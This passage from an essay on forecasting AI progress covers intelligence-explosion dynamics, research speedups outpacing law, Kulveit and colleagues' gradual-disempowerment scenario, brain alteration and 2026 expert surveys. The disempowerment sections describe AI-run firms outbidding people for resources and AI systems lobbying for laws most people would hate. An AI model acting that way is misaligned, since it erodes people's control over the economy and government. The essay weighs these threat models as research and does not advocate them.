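Here A is the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1, in which case A reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's equation for the world economy has the same form, with r equal to 1 + B.

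Ord points out that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas it really comes in rounds. Engineers (or AI systems) have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. Each round can add only a finite amount, so ability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. For that to happen, the rounds must keep getting shorter, without any lower limit.

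The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. On the faster computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need at least that long to make new chips. The three-month figure is invented, and real factories would probably need longer. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, and the fifth is complete at year four. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their growth is ordinary exponential growth, with speed rising sixteenfold every year.

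Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI as a whole. Progress would first speed up as AI took over more of the research, then continue at a constant percentage rate, faster than before, and finally level off as it approached some limit. That could be a limit on intelligence itself, but chips, training data or the need for experiments could impose one much earlier. The whole path would be an S-curve with a steeper middle than usual.

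He also warns that no measurement over a short period can confirm or exclude an explosion, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire course. The choice of scale can also change the curve's apparent shape. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points, but exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could become infinite too, but that would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR sets.

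The argument over infinity matters less than it might seem. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and that this alone would bring many of the dangers.

### Two clocks

Suppose research runs at ten times today's pace for ten years. Nobody has measured a speedup close to this (METR's figure for Anthropic was 1.9), but round numbers make the consequences easy to follow.

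| What passes in ten years | At today's pace | With research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Research, in years at today's rate | 10 | 100 |
| US presidential terms | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Human generations, at thirty years each | a third | a third |
| Presidential terms per century of research | 25 | 2.5 |

The last row shows what worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. A country that would normally hold 25 presidential elections in the time scientists took to make a century of discoveries would hold only two or three. Laws would fall further behind research in the same proportion. If legislators usually need eight years to regulate a new technology, research now advances by eight years in the meantime. At the faster pace, it would advance by what now takes eighty years, and the law might well regulate something nobody used any more.

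Forecasters who rely on base rates, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, have to decide whether each rate depends on the amount of research done or on calendar time. "About once every ten years" can mean once per ten years' worth of research or once per ten calendar years. Until now the two have been nearly the same, so hardly anyone has needed to distinguish them.

| Base rate | What drives it | Adjustment if research is ten times as fast |
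|---|---|---|
| New results in mathematics and software | Thinking and computing | Multiply the yearly rate by up to ten, or more |
| New drugs reaching patients | Laboratory work, then trials on human bodies | Shorten the laboratory stage but not the years of observation |
| Governments losing elections | The electoral calendar | None |
| Older voters giving way to younger ones | Births and deaths | None |
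| Time people take to learn a skill | Human memory and practice | None, unless AI teaches better |
| Accidents with new technologies | How many appear, and how long people have to learn about each | Raise it, by an unknown amount |

Most things worth forecasting depend on both how fast research moves and how fast its results spread. Imagine a technology that needs ten years of research and then twenty years to spread. If research became ten times as fast, the first stage would take one year, but the whole process would still take 21 years instead of 30. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the example also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because by year 21 researchers would have finished twenty more such technologies, all needing attention from the same legislators, managers and teachers.

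Good AI advisers might let people decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help significantly, but someone still has to read the advice and agree with it.

A forecaster's track record needs the same adjustment. Someone who has done well on ten-year questions about technology has shown skill at predicting ten years of research at its past pace. If research speeds up greatly, a ten-year question becomes more like the one Keynes faced in 1930, when he tried to predict economic life a hundred years ahead.

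### If people stop deciding and buying

Human constancy limits technological change only if people stay in charge of something that technology needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what happens if they do not, and its conclusion is the most serious objection to the constancy argument.

A person in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because somebody else wants the customer's work. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and workers' pay stayed near 60 percent of output for more than a century. So the economy serves human wants largely because it can't run without people. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Ian Morris explained modern values in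 much the same way.

If machines do most of the work, most income will no longer go to workers. A state could then rely on taxing AI companies instead of its citizens, which would give it less reason to care what its citizens think. Culture would also lose a safeguard. Until now, an idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human believers.

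Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In a hypothetical economy, households account for 70 percent of spending and AI-run businesses for the other 30 percent. If household spending grows by 2 percent a year and spending by AI-run businesses grows by 30 percent, after ten years households spend 22 percent more than before, but their share has fallen to 17 percent. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become hard to afford.

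Human nature would be the same in both cases, but it would have stopped being a good guide to what happens, as the nature of horses did. Horses wanted the same things in 1960 as in 1915, but the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million to about 3 million over those years.

The objection's logic is hard to fault, because a constant helps forecasters only to the extent that it influences the outcome. But there are several reasons to doubt that people will lose their influence.

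One objection to scenarios of gradual disempowerment by AI is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) complains that these scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas in history people have also organised, protested and reversed course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies that refuse to replace people with AI will lose to companies that do, and that the winners will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

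Jedlička is surely right that conflict is likely. But strikes work because employers need workers, and mass refusal to pay taxes works because governments need the money, so resistance would be strongest early and would weaken with every role that people gave up to AI. His argument also gives little reason to expect a predictable future. He expects more turning points than the scenarios allow, and he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". This would resemble a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

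Others have described smaller versions of this effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that young people may stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement more necessary. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Another reply is that people would own the machines, so shareholders would still decide what the economy produces even if nobody worked. This is partly right, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people comfortable. But the owners' wants would be the ones that mattered. If a few thousand people owned most of the AI, forecasters would need to know what those people were like, and facts about humanity in general would be a poor substitute.

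A third answer comes from Altman, who writes that we are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines, which should sustain demand for human company and human work. People still follow human chess champions decades after Deep Blue, which supports his view, but the users who grieved for GPT-4o are evidence against it. Even if he is right about what people will want to buy, that doesn't answer the objection that they may have a shrinking share of the money.

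Finally, engineers might build AI systems that faithfully pursue what people want, so that human wants would still determine what happens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it isn't enough for each system to obey its owner. An AI that loyally maximises a company's profits may lobby for laws that most people would hate, just as a loyal human employee might, but more effectively.

Neither the objection nor these replies settle whether people will keep their influence, but forecasters can watch how many decisions people hand over to AI. At present, even the researchers who use AI agents most heavily set the priorities themselves and judge the results. The more of these decisions people hand over, in companies and governments as well as laboratories, the less anyone can infer about the future from human nature.

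### Minds altered on purpose

The constancy argument could also fail if people change themselves. Pinker relied on the slowness of evolution, but that would then no longer keep minds stable. Altman thinks researchers may soon develop fast connections between brains and computers. He expects many people to live much as they do now, but thinks some will probably decide to "plug in".

A milder version has already begun. Hunger is one of the most universal human motives, and millions of people now take a weekly injection that reduces it. They still enjoy meals with their families, but a food company that assumed constant appetites would overestimate its sales. Kulveit and colleagues mention future drugs that would make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. Such drugs could affect many other wants, including the motivation for everyday activities.

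Human nature should still be a fair guide to the first alterations, because unaltered people will choose them. Those people will probably want relief from pain and anxiety, better memories, and advantages for their children. The second round is harder to predict. Someone who has become less anxious, or less interested in status, may choose further changes they would once have refused, and competition could push others to follow. After several rounds, the choices might have little to do with the wants Brown catalogued.

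Most of the process of altering human brains would be slow, though, because doctors have to test anything they put into a brain and patients have to trust it. A minority with altered brains might matter sooner if it included many of the people who run governments and AI companies.

### Which questions human nature can answer

Whether constancy helps with a forecast depends on what governs the answer.

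| What mainly governs the answer | Example | Best evidence | What human constancy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | How much computing can one power station support? | Physics and engineering | Nothing |
| Human wants | Will people pay to watch human athletes? | What people have kept choosing as technology changed | A good deal, while they have money to spend |
| Institutions | Will courts allow an AI system to own property? | Laws, elections and the length of past delays | Something about the quarrels, little about the verdict |
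| AI systems' own aims | What will an AI that controls a company do with its profits? | Tests of the system and knowledge of its training | Almost nothing |

Vinge's argument is strongest for the last row, because forecasters can't predict a machine's goals by asking what they would want in its place. They can still get some evidence by testing the systems that exist.

Interesting questions about the future usually have several parts, and it helps to consider them separately. For example, whether most adults will have paid jobs in 2045 depends partly on how many tasks machines can do and how much energy they need, which are engineering questions. It also depends on whether customers prefer a human nurse, teacher or waiter, and forecasters can learn something about that from the past. Legislators may require a human signature on a prescription or a verdict. If AI systems end up running many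 companies, the answer will also depend on whether those systems have any reason to hire people.

A question can also move from one row to another. What shops sell in 2030 will probably depend on what people want to buy. By 2060 it could depend on what AI-run suppliers find worth producing. Someone who had spent thirty years successfully forecasting shopping from human wants might not notice the change until the forecasts began to fail.

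### What the 2026 surveys measured

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, one of several expert surveys that year. It covered when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen this century and, assuming it does, named 2047. The median expert gave a similar probability and, on the same assumption, named 2050.

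The panel also predicted METR's time horizons, using a stricter version that requires 80 percent success instead of 50.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the institute asked the three groups for their forecasts in the spring. All three therefore expected it to double once, or slightly more, in about eight months, which is close to the pace METR had reported in 2025. If the stricter horizon has instead been doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in November for the usual one, it will be around seven hours by the end of the year and will pass eight early in 2027. The groups would then have underestimated AI, as forecasters did in the institute's 2022 tournament.

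The public's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Someone who expects the horizon to double in eight months, but the next one and a half doublings to take more than ten years, must expect progress to slow drastically. More likely, most people answered each question by intuition.

These forecasters take the job seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel's first three surveys, found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and that their written explanations ran to more than 460,000 words. But the superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, which mostly concern things that change slowly, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

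The wording of a question can also distort the result. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented panellists' answers to a question about AI progress as estimates of how likely each scenario was. The panellists had been predicting how the panel would later judge events, and the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

Individual experts also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks forecasters including Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who both moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. They may have been right to change their estimates each time, given what they had learned, but a date that moves both ways within two years is a poor basis for a plan.

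Differences between groups are often more informative than the dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73 percent of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the American public. The two groups were closer on companionship. Experts expected 30 percent of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040, and the public expected 20 percent. Everybody has some experience of loneliness, which may be why expertise made less difference there.

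Surveys are better at measuring the present. Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record, a survey it plans to repeat regularly. Repeating the questions could show whether people's attitudes are keeping up with the technology, which would be direct evidence about human change, the slower of the two kinds of change.
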